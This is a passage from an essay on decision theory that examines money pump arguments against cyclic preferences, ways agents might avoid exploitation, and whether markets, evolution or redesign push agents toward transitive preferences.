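This works only if rationality forbids him to care about which alternatives he turned down, apart from what turning them down shows about him. People do seem to care about that. Someone may enjoy a quiet evening more because they refused a party, and it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. The money pump can't show that it is a mistake, because no pump is possible unless we already assume that it is.

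Gustafsson's other example is the cycle from population ethics. To use a money pump on someone with those preferences, we need a series of choices in which the same extra people could exist with either barely worthwhile lives or slightly better ones. Some philosophers hold that a person's origin is essential to her. On an extreme version of this view, she could have come into existence only through the exact chain of causes that produced her. The two populations result from different series of choices, so they would have different causal histories, and the extra people in one couldn't be the extra people in the other.

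He replies that if the basic laws of physics don't distinguish past from future, we should expect the same of whatever is essential to a person. Nobody believes that a given person could die in only one way, so we shouldn't believe that she could have come into existence in only one way.

He is probably right to reject the extreme view. But it is odd for the rationality of someone's preferences about populations to depend on the metaphysics of birth. If Broome is right that "better than" can't be cyclic, the beliefs behind those preferences are contradictory whether or not people have essential origins. Tastes are harder to criticise in this way. If a cycle of tastes could never affect any series of choices, it is difficult to say what would be wrong with it.

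### The exploiter as a measuring device

Economists also use imaginary exploiters to measure how inconsistent a shopper's purchases are, and for this purpose it doesn't matter how rare real exploiters are. Economists usually observe what people buy, not what they prefer. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for the same price or less, they say she has *revealed* a preference for the one she bought. These revealed preferences can form a cycle. In 2011, Echenique and colleagues proposed measuring how severe a cycle is with the Money Pump Index, which is the money a trader could make from the cycle as a share of what the shopper spent on the purchases in it.

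In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) gives an example of a shopper who buys baskets of the same three goods at different prices.

| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices at first purchase | 11 (bought) | 8 |
| Prices at second purchase | 7 | 9 (bought) |

At the first purchase, she bought basket 1 although basket 2 cost 3 less, so having basket 1 instead must have been worth at least 3 to her. At the second, she bought basket 2 although basket 1 cost 2 less, so having basket 2 instead must have been worth at least 2. A trader who sold her both upgrades for those amounts would make 5. She spent 20 altogether, so the index is 5/20, or 0.25.

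In Kader's example, the shopper also makes a third purchase, for 15. This creates two more circles, one with the second purchase, which scores 0.125, and one through all three, which scores 0.20. Echenique and colleagues recommended using the mean or median over all the circles, and the mean here is about 0.19. So her average score has fallen, although the most a trader could make from her has risen from 5 to 7. The average is very hard to calculate for long shopping records, since twenty-five purchases contain over a trillion potential circles of length ten. Kader offers a way to estimate it from a random sample.

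The index measures how much money a trader could extract from a shopper's inconsistent purchases, as a share of what she spent on them. It doesn't depend on anyone actually trying to extract it. Nor does it measure how likely she is to lose that money or what caused the inconsistency.

Someone with cyclic preferences may lose money even without an exploiter. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, describe a shopper who buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are 1 and 2. When the prices later change to 2 and 1, she buys two of the first and one of the second. Each time she buys more of the more expensive good and spends 5. If she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, each would have cost her 4. A trader could make 2 by buying the baskets in the cheaper order and selling them to her at the prices she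 was already paying. Without him, she would spend just as much, and the shops would get the extra 2. Lanier and colleagues prove more generally that the most a trader could extract from a shopper's purchases equals the least she can have overpaid for the satisfaction she got from them, across all reasonable ways of assigning satisfaction to baskets.

This looks like what the pragmatic reading was missing, a loss that happens without an exploiter. But such a loss can have causes other than cyclic preferences. The shopper in the example would behave the same way if her tastes were orderly and she was relying on last time's prices. Lanier and colleagues show how to recover the tastes of someone who makes this kind of mistake. On that account, she needs to correct her information about prices, not her tastes.

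The trader in Lanier and colleagues' paper can also profit from purchases that contain no cycle. Suppose someone has just been paid and buys ten apples at $2 each. The next week she is short of money and buys five at $1 each. She has spent $25, but would have spent $20 if she had bought five the first week and ten the second. By the paper's measure, a trader could make $5 from her. But in the second week, ten apples would have cost more than she spent, so her choice of five doesn't show that she prefers five to ten. She likes having more apples, and she bought most of them in the week when she had money.

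## Agents who keep their cycles and avoid being exploited

Even if an exploiter finds the coffee drinker and explains his offers to her, she may still keep her money. Defenders of cyclic preferences have proposed several ways she could do this, but Levy remarks that the usual ones avoid the threat without resolving the irrationality behind it. That objection is serious only on the symptomatic reading. If the loss is what makes her preferences irrational, avoiding it leaves no irrationality to resolve.

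### Refusing to deal

The simplest precaution for an agent with cyclic preferences is to trade with nobody. This protects her from every exploiter, but she also loses whatever she would have gained from honest traders. Suppose she meets 70 traders, that each honest one would leave her $10 better off, and that a scheme like the dean's would cost her $60.

| Exploiters among the 70 | Gains from honest traders | Losses to exploiters | Result of dealing with everyone |
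|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $690 | $60 | +$630 |
| 10 | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| 20 | $500 | $1,200 | −$700 |

The agent loses as much to one exploiter as it gains from six honest traders, so refusing everyone is better than dealing with everyone only when more than one trader in seven is an exploiter. This threshold depends on how much a pump takes. If it takes five cents, refusing is better only when more than 200 traders in 201 are exploiters. If it takes a million dollars, refusing is better when more than about one trader in 100,000 is an exploiter.

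Someone with orderly preferences could have dealt with all 70 traders in the first row and kept the $690. The cycle costs the coffee drinker $60 if she deals with everyone and $690 if she deals with no one. On the pragmatic reading, then, refusing to trade doesn't defend her preferences against the charge of irrationality, and it strengthens that charge unless exploiters are common.

An agent with cyclic preferences would do better to refuse only the exploiters. She ought to be able to recognise them, since a money pump counts against her only if she knows the whole plan in advance. If she can leave the café with her one-lump cup, she will, because she predicts that if she stays she will end up paying for the same cup, and she prefers to have it without paying. She escapes without changing her preferences or acting against any of them. In the Upfront Money Pump, she can't leave so easily.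 To walk away, she has to turn down three offers in a row, and she knows she would accept the second.

Schick's original advice was to refuse as soon as one sees where the trades are leading. Dougherty designed a pump in which seeing this doesn't help. His customer Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she starts with a pint of each. Mr Whippee will offer her three swaps, whatever she does about the others:

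- a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money
- a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry
- a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate

If she accepts all three, she has the same three pints and less money. Yet she has a reason to accept each of them. Suppose she is going to accept the second and third. If she also accepts the first, she ends up with one pint of each flavour and slightly less money. If she refuses it, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. So accepting gives her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and the money, and she prefers the strawberry. She has the same reason to accept the first swap whatever she does about the other two, so she doesn't need to predict her own choices. Similar reasoning applies to the second and third swaps.

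Dougherty admits that this pump doesn't work on someone whose preferences become orderly once she has two pints or more, although he thinks her preferences for single pints look irrational too. He also admits that it relies on no choice affecting the others. If refusing the first swap would lead Jones to refuse the rest, she would be choosing between three pints with all her money and the same three pints with less, so she would refuse.

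### Dropping the cycle when the pump appears

Paul Anand, Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick all objected in 1993 that people are free to change their preferences. The coffee drinker would have to change only a single preference, because if she stops preferring three lumps to one, she keeps her cup without paying.

Gustafsson agrees that changing one's preferences is not irrational, but he thinks that someone who has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid paying has conceded the argument. Hansson had suggested that the arrival of new options changes the agent's mind. Gustafsson replies that no new options arrive in his money pumps, because the agent knows about every option from the start.

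How much the coffee drinker has conceded by changing her preferences depends on why she changed them. A machinist who takes off his scarf before starting the lathe doesn't show that wearing a scarf is irrational. On the pragmatic reading, she may have done much the same. Her cycle was harmless until the exploiter arrived, and she can return to it when he leaves. Gustafsson needs his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability again to conclude that she should never have had the cycle.

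On the symptomatic reading, she would be making a real concession if she changed her mind because she saw that her three preferences did not fit together. Gustafsson interprets people's actual behaviour this way. Arkes and colleagues found in 2016 that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously, and he thinks that those who revise their preferences seem to have learned the lesson of the argument. Perhaps they have, but they would behave the same way if they had only noticed that they were losing money. Someone who later goes back to her old cycle has learned only to watch out for exploiters.

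It is also doubtful that she could change her tastes on demand. Gustafsson argues that if she can, we should include the decision to change them among her options. We can then suppose that losing her sweet tooth would take $5 worth of effort. If the exploiter wants only a few cents, she will prefer to pay him. Dougherty adds that since the question is whether cyclic preferences are rationally permissible, we should consider people who keep them.

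### Sticking to a plan

She can also escape by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers, and then refusing them. Edward McClennen defended this policy, known as resolute choice, in a 1990 book. According to Rabinowicz, a resolute agent looks at every outcome she could reach, picks one that is worth choosing from the whole set, and follows the path that leads to it. If the coffee drinker's cycle is benign, so that she can judge some cup worth choosing from the full list, this policy will save her money. If it is vicious, no plan is justified, and she doesn't know which one to follow. McClennen avoided this difficulty by assuming that some option is always worth choosing.

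The difficulty comes at the last offer. Having refused twice, she can swap her one-lump cup for three lumps, which she prefers, at no charge. Gustafsson says it would be irrational to refuse, since her preferences are supposed to take account of everything she cares about. He considers the reply that the plan has served her well, because without it she would have ended up paying for her cup. That was a good reason to adopt the plan, but by the last offer she can no longer end up paying. She can only keep one lump or take the three she prefers.

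McClennen himself answered that adopting a plan changes what the agent later thinks worth choosing, so by the last offer she no longer wants the three lumps. That makes his proposal another way of changing her preferences, so Gustafsson can give the same reply as before.

A stronger version says that once she has adopted a plan, she can't depart from it, like Odysseus after his crew tied him to the mast. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people still seem able to break their plans. He also argues that the ability to bind herself would again be an extra option that the original pump doesn't contain. Rabinowicz rejects a similar argument against planning in general. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot". She still faces each offer when it comes and could give in, so allowing her to be resolute doesn't change the problem.

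Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires her to be resolute, though. In a 1995 paper he proposed a compromise he calls wise choice, in which the agent considers only plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. Whether she avoids exploitation then depends on how well she can control herself over time. He thinks people differ in this ability, partly because of training and perhaps partly because of genes.

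If he is right, two people with the same cyclic preferences can face the same exploiter, and the strong-willed one will keep her money while the weak-willed one pays. Someone who holds the pragmatic reading can accept this, but must then say that cycles are irrational only in people with too little self-control. On the symptomatic reading, either both women have the same fault or neither does. Wise choice is still a problem for Gustafsson's argument, because if the strong-willed woman breaches no requirement of rationality by keeping to her plan, her preferences don't *force* her to breach one. So Gustafsson needs to show that every way of being resolute is either irrational or unavailable in his pumps.

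### Minding being pumped

The coffee drinker might avoid being exploited without using willpower if she disliked exploitation. Schick suggested in 1986 that someone can ordinarily prefer a cup at a price to a two-lump cup, but prefer the two-lump cup to *paying for a cup she could have kept for nothing*. She would then turn down the first offer and take the two-lump cup at the second.

This objection relies on the fact that people care about more than what they end up with. *A confusion about preference orderings* says that the money pump assumes, among other things, that past trades don't affect what the agent now prefers, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points to people who care about the whole course of events. If an agent's preferences can depend on how she got a cup, the exploiter can't count on her to treat the same cup the same way each time.

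Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about being pumped for its own sake. He starts with the older scheme, in which the agent has already traded her one-lump cup for a three-lump cup, and that for a two-lump cup. She can now pay to get the one-lump cup back. She once had it for nothing, but that chance has gone, and she should ignore it like any other sunk cost. Someone standing in the rain who has left her umbrella at home has much the same choice. She could have had an umbrella for free, but that is a poor reason not to buy one if she would rather have it than the money.

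This is convincing for the older scheme. In the Upfront Money Pump, however, the agent has lost nothing when the first offer comes. Gustafsson says the agent can still predict that she won't keep the cup for free, since she knows what she would choose later, so she should treat its loss as a future sunk cost.

That reply fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He thinks paying for the cup is irrational because she *could* keep it for free by refusing every offer. But if she can keep it in the sense that makes paying irrational, it is odd to tell her that she has in effect lost it when she minds paying. Gustafsson could reply that the only thing wrong with paying is the wasted money, which she already minds, and that a separate dislike of being pumped counts the same loss twice.

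People sometimes have a separate dislike of this kind, and it doesn't always seem irrational. A diner may walk out of a restaurant that adds an unfair charge to the bill, even though she knows she will eat a worse meal elsewhere for the same money. She objects to how the owner is treating her. If the coffee drinker feels this way about exploiters, it would be hard to call her mistaken about sunk costs.

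But this kind of objection protects her only from people who treat her badly. In the café with the waiter and the back room, no one is taking advantage of her, so she will still pay the extra five cents. To avoid that loss, she would have to dislike paying for what she could have had for free even when nobody is to blame, and paying in such cases is closer to what Gustafsson calls irrational.

### Choosing with the full list in mind

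Self-regulation is the proposed way to keep cyclic preferences and avoid exploitation that has led to the most direct exchange. Arif Ahmed defends it in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), and Gustafsson replies to him at length. The arguments below follow Gustafsson's account. A self-regulating agent asks what she would choose if she could pick from all the outcomes she could reach. She then avoids, if she can, any option that might rationally lead to an outcome she would not have chosen from that set.

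In the Upfront Money Pump, the list contains the three cups, plus the one-lump cup at a price. Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, she may choose any of the three cups, but not the one-lump cup at a price. So she turns down the first offer and takes two lumps at the second, since she prefers two lumps to three. She pays nothing and keeps her cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson's main reply is that the reasoning behind the money pump also applies to self-regulating people, and already shows that turning down the first offer is irrational.

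Ahmed makes two responses. One is that self-regulating people still avoid exploitation, even if this reasoning proves them irrational. Gustafsson calls that irrelevant, because he is asking whether rationality requires acyclic preferences.

Ahmed and Gustafsson are answering different questions. Ahmed's response is about whether someone with cyclic preferences has to lose money. Sobel (2022) asked a question close to this in *Money Pumps* about a man called George, whose cyclic preferences he thought could be reasonable. He wanted to know in what circumstances they would make George a money pump. Gustafsson wants to know whether a fully rational person could have such preferences. A person can be irrational and lose nothing, so Ahmed can be right that the coffee drinker keeps her money while Gustafsson is right that she is irrational.

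On the pragmatic reading, Ahmed's question is the one that matters. If self-regulation reliably protects people with cyclic preferences, those preferences needn't make them worse off, and the pragmatic reading gives us no reason to call the preferences irrational. On the symptomatic reading, the coffee drinker may have prevented the symptom without removing its cause, as aspirin can lower a fever without curing the illness.

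But Gustafsson's argument needs the agent's preferences to force her into a breach of rationality. If refusing the first offer is rational, they don't, and Ahmed's escape is relevant after all. Ahmed's other response challenges Gustafsson's claim that refusing is irrational. He suggests that, taking her later choices as given, she should pick the option whose result she would choose from all the outcomes she could have reached. She can predict that refusing leads to two lumps and accepting leads to a cup she pays for. Of all those outcomes, only the two-lump cup is a permissible choice, so she should refuse.

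Gustafsson objects that this assumes the point at issue, because it is basically self-regulation again. He is right, but his own reasoning has a similar gap. He argues that she should accept because she will end up with either two lumps or her own cup at a price, and she prefers the second. This assumes that her preference between two outcomes settles what she should do even when other plans would lead to other outcomes, which someone with a benign cycle denies.

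Gustafsson also points out that Ahmed's suggestion is compatible with backward induction for people whose preferences conform to expected utility theory. He may intend this as a sign that cyclic preferences are the problem. But this compatibility also means that we can't use cases involving such people to find out which way of choosing is correct, because both are acceptable in those cases.

### A pump that uses chance

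Gustafsson also gives a reply that doesn't depend on that dispute. He describes a money pump that takes money even from people who self-regulate. His version uses two chance events, but a single die is enough.

The coffee drinker holds a ticket for one of the three cups, and the throw of the die will decide which. Before the throw, the exploiter offers to leave her alone if she pays him a cent. If she refuses, he will wait for the result and then offer, for two cents, to swap her cup for the one she likes better.

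| Die | Ticket if she keeps it for free | Ticket if she pays the cent | What she gets if she refuses and then swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | One lump | One lump, less 1 cent | Three lumps, less 2 cents |
| 3 or 4 | Two lumps | Two lumps, less 1 cent | One lump, less 2 cents |
| 5 or 6 | Three lumps | Three lumps, less 1 cent | Two lumps, less 2 cents |

She knows she would accept the swap whatever the die showed, because she would always prefer the new cup by more than two cents. So she has an equal chance of each cup whether or not she takes the first offer, but refusing it will cost her two cents and taking it costs one. She therefore pays the cent, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

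Self-regulation can't help her here. It requires her to avoid, if she can, options that may lead to something she wouldn't choose from the full list. But that list includes the free ticket, which she prefers to both of the results she can expect to reach. Whatever she does at the first offer leads to a result she wouldn't choose from the full list, so she can decide only by her preference between the two results.

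A defender of cycles should question the comparison between the last two columns. Gustafsson makes the seemingly mild assumption that if two tickets give the same chances of the same cups, the agent must prefer the one with the smaller charge. But she could also compare the columns row by row, and she presumably prefers what the last column gives her whichever way the die falls. If she chooses by rows, she will refuse to pay the cent, wait for the throw, and pay two cents for a cup she likes better than the one she has, so nobody will have charged her for something she already had.

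Gustafsson mentions the row-by-row comparison in a footnote, where he uses it against the person with cyclic preferences. The free ticket is better than the ticket in the last column if she compares their odds, because it gives the same chances without the charge. But the ticket in the last column is better if she compares them row by row. She therefore can't accept both ways of comparing tickets, although each seems reasonable.

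This conflict may support the symptomatic reading better than the pump does, since it exists before anybody offers her anything. It also affects people who self-regulate, keep to their plans or stay at home, as long as they have preferences about tickets as well as cups. She can escape it by rejecting one of the comparisons, but then she has to say either that she prefers a ticket that is worse by two cents and otherwise gives the same chances, or that she may decline to prefer a ticket that would give her something better however the die fell. Neither claim is easy to make, and a defender of cycles who relies on good grounds for each preference needs good grounds for one of these too.

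### A cycle that never governs a choice

The self-regulating coffee drinker would rather pay for her own cup than have two lumps of sugar, but she takes the two lumps. The resolute drinker prefers three lumps to one, but keeps one. If they always chose against their preferences like this, we might wonder whether they had those preferences at all.

If a preference is just what a person's choices reveal, agents who never act on a cycle don't have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson instead takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options mentally if one were to compare them, so on his view a person could have cyclic preferences and never act on them. Rabinowicz treats preferences as judgments about pairs of options, which also weakens the connection between preference and action.

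On either of these views, a cycle still affects the choices of an agent who regulates herself. If the coffee drinker is offered two cups, with nothing before or after, she will choose according to her cyclic preferences. She consults the full list only when other outcomes are within reach. For the cycle to have no effect on her choices, we would have to imagine a woman who treats all the coffee she will ever drink as one long series of choices. She went through the full list years ago, settled on two lumps, and has ordered two ever since, even in cafés that serve only one lump or two, although she says she would still rather have one.

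She might mean something by this. A man who is afraid of flying may still fly every week, and we can tell he is afraid because he sweats during take-off and is relieved to land. Similarly, if the woman is a little disappointed whenever the two-lump cup arrives, it makes sense to say she prefers the other. If she feels no such disappointment, it is hard to see what she means.

If an agent never acts on her cyclic preferences, they can never cost her anything, so the pragmatic reading gives no reason to criticize them. If cyclic preferences are themselves inconsistent, as the symptomatic reading holds, hers presumably are too, but no money pump could reveal this, because a pump works only on people who act on their preferences.

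Never acting on cyclic preferences would be a strange way to defend them, though. The woman with the Christmas ornaments prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is more vivid, and she thinks this is a good reason to choose it. If she never acts on that preference, for fear of being led around the cycle and exploited, the ball's vividness no longer affects what she buys.

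## Would exploitation push agents toward transitive preferences?

Someone who isn't convinced that cyclic preferences are irrational may still expect them to die out. If the dean takes $60 from every candidate whose preferences run in a circle, those candidates will presumably learn from it, run out of money, or lose ground to rivals with orderly preferences. Something similar could happen to firms, animals and computer programs. We can call this the selection argument: losses, competition or redesign will remove exploitable agents or make them consistent. It predicts which preferences agents will end up with, and it needs four premises:

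1. Agents with cyclic preferences meet exploiters.
2. Their losses matter to whatever decides their future, such as their wealth, their number of offspring or a designer's opinion of them.
3. Becoming consistent is the cheapest way to stop losing.
4. Some process, such as learning, bankruptcy or retraining, can make them consistent or replace them with agents who are.

In the lecture *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) distinguishes two ways economists use money pumps to rule out unusual tastes and beliefs. Some argue that the trades would bankrupt consumers with such tastes or beliefs, who would then play no important part in the economy. Others argue that we rarely see such trades, so the preferences behind them must be rare too. The second argument fails if something stops people with those preferences from making the trades.

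### The cost of each way out

Suppose a woman with cyclic preferences has a chance *q* of meeting an exploiter in any year, and would lose *L* to him. If she does nothing, her expected yearly loss is *qL*. She could instead become transitive, losing *k* a year in effort and any enjoyment she gives up. Or she could keep her cyclic preferences and guard against exploiters, losing *w* a year in time spent checking offers and honest trades she turns down by mistake. If guarding always works, becoming transitive is her best choice only if *k* is less than both *qL* and *w*.

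| Chance of an exploiter (*q*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss (*qL*) | Cost of becoming transitive (*k*) | Cost of wariness (*w*) | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $60 | $0.60 | $1 | $2 | Keep the cycle and accept the risk |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 | $2 | Become transitive |
| 0.01 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 | $0.50 | Keep the cycle and be wary |

The selection argument succeeds only when exploitation is expensive and wariness is more burdensome than consistency. If wariness is less burdensome, raising the stakes makes no difference, because a wary agent avoids losing a million dollars as easily as $1,000. The longer versions of the Upfront Money Pump, which raise the stakes, therefore help the argument less than one might expect.

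Wariness doesn't always prevent exploitation. The coffee drinker who regulates her choices still pays in the money pump that uses a die. But the selection argument concerns the exploiters that agents actually meet, and most of them will use cruder schemes than the ones philosophers design.

The model also treats *q*, the chance of meeting an exploiter, as fixed, but there would be fewer exploiters if there were fewer people to exploit. Suppose that *q* is a tenth of the share of people who have cyclic preferences, and that the other figures are those in the top row. If everyone has cyclic preferences, each person expects to lose $6 a year, so it is worth paying $1 to become transitive. As people do so, *q* falls. Once only one person in six still has cyclic preferences, *q* is one in sixty and the expected loss is $1 a year, so the remaining people gain nothing by changing.

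Exploiters also have to know what their customers want. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays again and again to move between the same cities. She looks like a money pump, but she may care about the journey as well as where she is. If so, a seller who thinks he is exploiting her is just selling her trips she wants. To exploit people reliably, he would have to be unusually well informed, knowing how they see their options as well as how they rank them.

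Even where all four premises hold, they don't quite lead to transitivity. The simplest money pumps don't work on the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, although she violates Transitivity. Exploiters who rely on those pumps would push people only as far as Acyclicity. They also wouldn't push everyone toward the same ranking, since the drinker with the cycle can protect herself equally well by reversing any one of her three preferences.

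### When exploiters compete

The selection argument seems strongest in markets, which are full of people looking for a profit. Gustafsson reports two reasons Etchart gave in 2002 for doubting that people with cyclic preferences would suffer much even there. Etchart thought that most people are themselves inconsistent over time and wouldn't do to others what they wouldn't want done to them. She also thought that competition among exploiters would bring down the price. Gustafsson replies that some exploiters are consistent, and some don't live by the golden rule. He adds that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money.

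The reply about competition is right if ten exploiters share a fixed fee. If they undercut one another, the fee itself falls, and so does the victim's loss. Laibson works through a case of this kind with a consumer he calls Naif, who has 3 units to consume on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. On any day, Naif gives each later day half the weight of the present one. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts for the three days, then on the first day he tries to maximise

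ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃),

but on the second day he tries to maximise ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃. On the first day he weighs the second and third days equally, and by the second day he no longer does. He doesn't see this change coming.

| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader without rivals | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Naif's starting amounts | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
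| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The lone trader offers Naif exchanges that he is only just willing to accept, so Naif ends up with less on every day and the trader keeps about a third of a unit. When traders compete, they have to exchange one unit for one unit. Naif still makes a plan and then undoes it, but he finishes with what he had at the start.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she began with, even if her preferences change over time and her beliefs about her own future behaviour are wrong. They add that we can't infer from the absence of such trades whether people have standard preferences. If competition protects people with inconsistent preferences, there may be many of them even though money pumps are rare.

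But the theorem doesn't cover the coffee drinker. It assumes time-separable preferences, which rank options by adding up a separate value for each period, so Naif's ranking on any one day is transitive. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Gabrieli and Ghosal showed in 2013 that a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist if preferences over time are not transitive. This might happen with the coffee drinker. If sellers offer all three cups at the same price, she prefers another cup to whichever she has, so no supply of the three cups would match her demand.

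There is also reason to think that competition would protect her less well than it protects Naif. Laibson contrasts two people with absurd beliefs about apples. One thinks that eating an apple will save his life, so he would pay $10 million for one, but he is safe because shops sell apples to everybody at the same price. The other thinks that only apples from one farm will save him, and the farmer, who knows this, can charge what he likes. In the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter is in the farmer's position, because he is selling his own departure, which nobody else can supply. If ten exploiters come one after another, each with his own set of three offers, the coffee drinker pays all ten, provided that the small charges don't change her preferences between cups. On this point Gustafsson's reply to Etchart holds up, at least while no rival offers her a better way out.

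Foresight would protect Naif but not the coffee drinker. Laibson shows that a consumer who predicted his own change of mind would keep 3, 2 and 1 even when facing a lone trader. In an earlier version of the theorem that allows for transaction costs (Yariv and Laibson 2004), again only consumers with mistaken beliefs about their future behaviour are likely to suffer a Dutch book. The Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, works on people who predict their own behaviour perfectly.

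The exploitation that best survives competition in real markets seems to rely on ignorance rather than cyclic preferences. Laibson's example is a bank that hides its fees. Suppose an account costs the bank $100 a year to run, and half the customers pay $90 in fees that they didn't foresee and that cost the bank nothing. Competition then drives the advertised price down to $55. The careless customers pay a total of $145, while the careful ones pay $55 and spend, say, $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees. An honest bank that charged $100 and explained its rivals' fees would gain nothing, because customers who understood the explanation would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees for a total of $65. So the losses continue, and no bank has a reason to teach customers how to avoid them. But the careless customers already have transitive preferences, and they need information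 about fees instead.

Competition can also leave people worse off without reducing their wealth. Laibson describes a consumer like Naif who begins with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, trades freely at one for one, and ends with 3, 2 and 1. He is worse off by his own standards on each of the three days. But his total is still 6, so a process that responds only to wealth would not respond to his loss.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied whether markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. They found that if people can trade freely on every future event, only patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run and whose share of consumption dwindles to nothing. Accurate beliefs help, other things being equal. If people can't make all those trades, the result may not hold, and markets may not favour accurate beliefs.

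This result is about beliefs, and its traders don't have cyclic preferences, but the role of patience in it suggests that people with cyclic preferences could grow richer despite being exploited, if they save enough. Suppose a man and a woman each earn 5 per cent a year on their savings. He has transitive preferences and spends the whole 5 per cent. She has cyclic preferences, loses 1 per cent of her savings a year to exploiters and spends another 3 per cent. After seventy years, he has the same amount of money as when he began, while she has twice as much and still has cyclic preferences.

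### Cycles in nature

Natural selection has acted for far longer than any market. If inconsistent choices were reliably harmful, we might expect animals to have evolved to avoid them, and many do. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, experiments have found transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies, roundworms and even slime moulds.

The fruit flies show why this gives the selection argument little support. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, offered males a choice between females from different inbred lines, and the males' choices ranked ten such lines in a single order. Choosing this way also gave the males more offspring. If males choose whichever female is likely to bear more young, their choices will be transitive because "more than" is transitive. Transitive preferences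 can therefore be a side effect of pursuing one goal well, without exploitation having selected for them.

Some animals have cyclic preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that roundworms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers had searched for a combination of doses that would produce a cycle. They also ruled out the possibility that each worm had a transitive ranking and the cycle appeared only in the group's combined choices, as can happen with voters. A worm in the soil may seldom meet exactly that combination, and it would probably lose little if it did, so the cycle could last indefinitely.

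Stakes seem to matter for monkeys too. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a monkey called Ada made choices between foods that formed several cycles when she was full. Hungry monkeys chose more consistently. This fits the premise that losses must matter, since a full monkey loses little by taking the wrong food. But Ada met most pairs only twice, so some of her cycles may reflect foods she liked about equally.

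The greater problem for the selection argument is that natural selection can favour intransitive choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that a fitness-maximising strategy can produce them. An animal's future prospects depend on all the options around it, including those it doesn't take, because it may need one of those after a run of bad luck. A bird might sensibly try an unreliable feeding site if a dependable one is also available, and avoid the unreliable one otherwise.

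Two of these biologists and a colleague, Peter Trimmer, found another reason. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains it using fruit. Each fruit takes a different amount of time to handle, so even if an animal prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple, we can't tell whether it should choose an orange or an apple when offered both.

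A made-up example shows how this can produce a full cycle. Suppose an animal searches for a minute, eats one thing it has found, and then searches again. A berry gives 5 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, a nut gives 7 and takes 2 minutes, and a snail gives 9 and takes 3 minutes. Where nuts grow, every search finds one. Berries and snails are rarer, and a search finds each of them only one time in ten where they are present. The animal lives in a place with two of the three foods, and when it finds both at once it has to choose. The table shows how much energy it gets per minute in the long run.

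| Foods in the area | Energy per minute from each choice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Berries and nuts | Berry 2.345, nut 2.333 | Berry |
| Nuts and snails | Nut 2.333, snail 2.323 | Nut |
| Snails and berries | Snail 0.971, berry 0.956 | Snail |

Where there are nuts, the next good meal is always a minute away, so the animal should take whatever is quicker to eat. Where there are none, most searches find nothing, so it should take the bigger meal. It therefore does best by choosing berries over nuts, nuts over snails, and snails over berries. If its preferences were transitive and it took berries over snails, it would get about 1.5 per cent less energy where those are the only foods.

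A defender of Acyclicity can say that this animal has no cycle, because a snail in a place full of nuts is a different option from a snail where there is little else to eat. Broome's Maurice had a similar defence. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* attributes some apparent violations to changes in the animal's own state. This defence may well save Acyclicity. But someone who predicts that selection will produce transitive choices has to say in advance how to describe the options. Otherwise, any observed cycle can be redescribed as choices among different options, and the prediction can't fail.

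### Machines

The selection argument might seem to suit artificial agents better than people or animals, because designers can correct a program and put the correction into every copy. If a company finds that its purchasing software loses money by trading in circles, it will act to stop the losses.

Programmers whose software is being exploited could rebuild its preferences, or they could add a rule that it must never pay to return to something it already had. The rule might take an afternoon to write. A program that could rewrite itself would face the same choice, and it might add an internal charge on trades between the items in its cycle and leave its preferences alone. Such a rule wouldn't stop every possible money pump, but it only has to stop the ones the program meets. Easier redesign reduces both *k*, the effort of changing the preferences, and *w*, the effort of working around them,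 and the argument works only if *k* is smaller than *w*.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' preferences form cycles. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 short descriptions that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They required one-letter answers, asked each question with the options in both orders, and combined the results. Then they checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had fewer cycles, and in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

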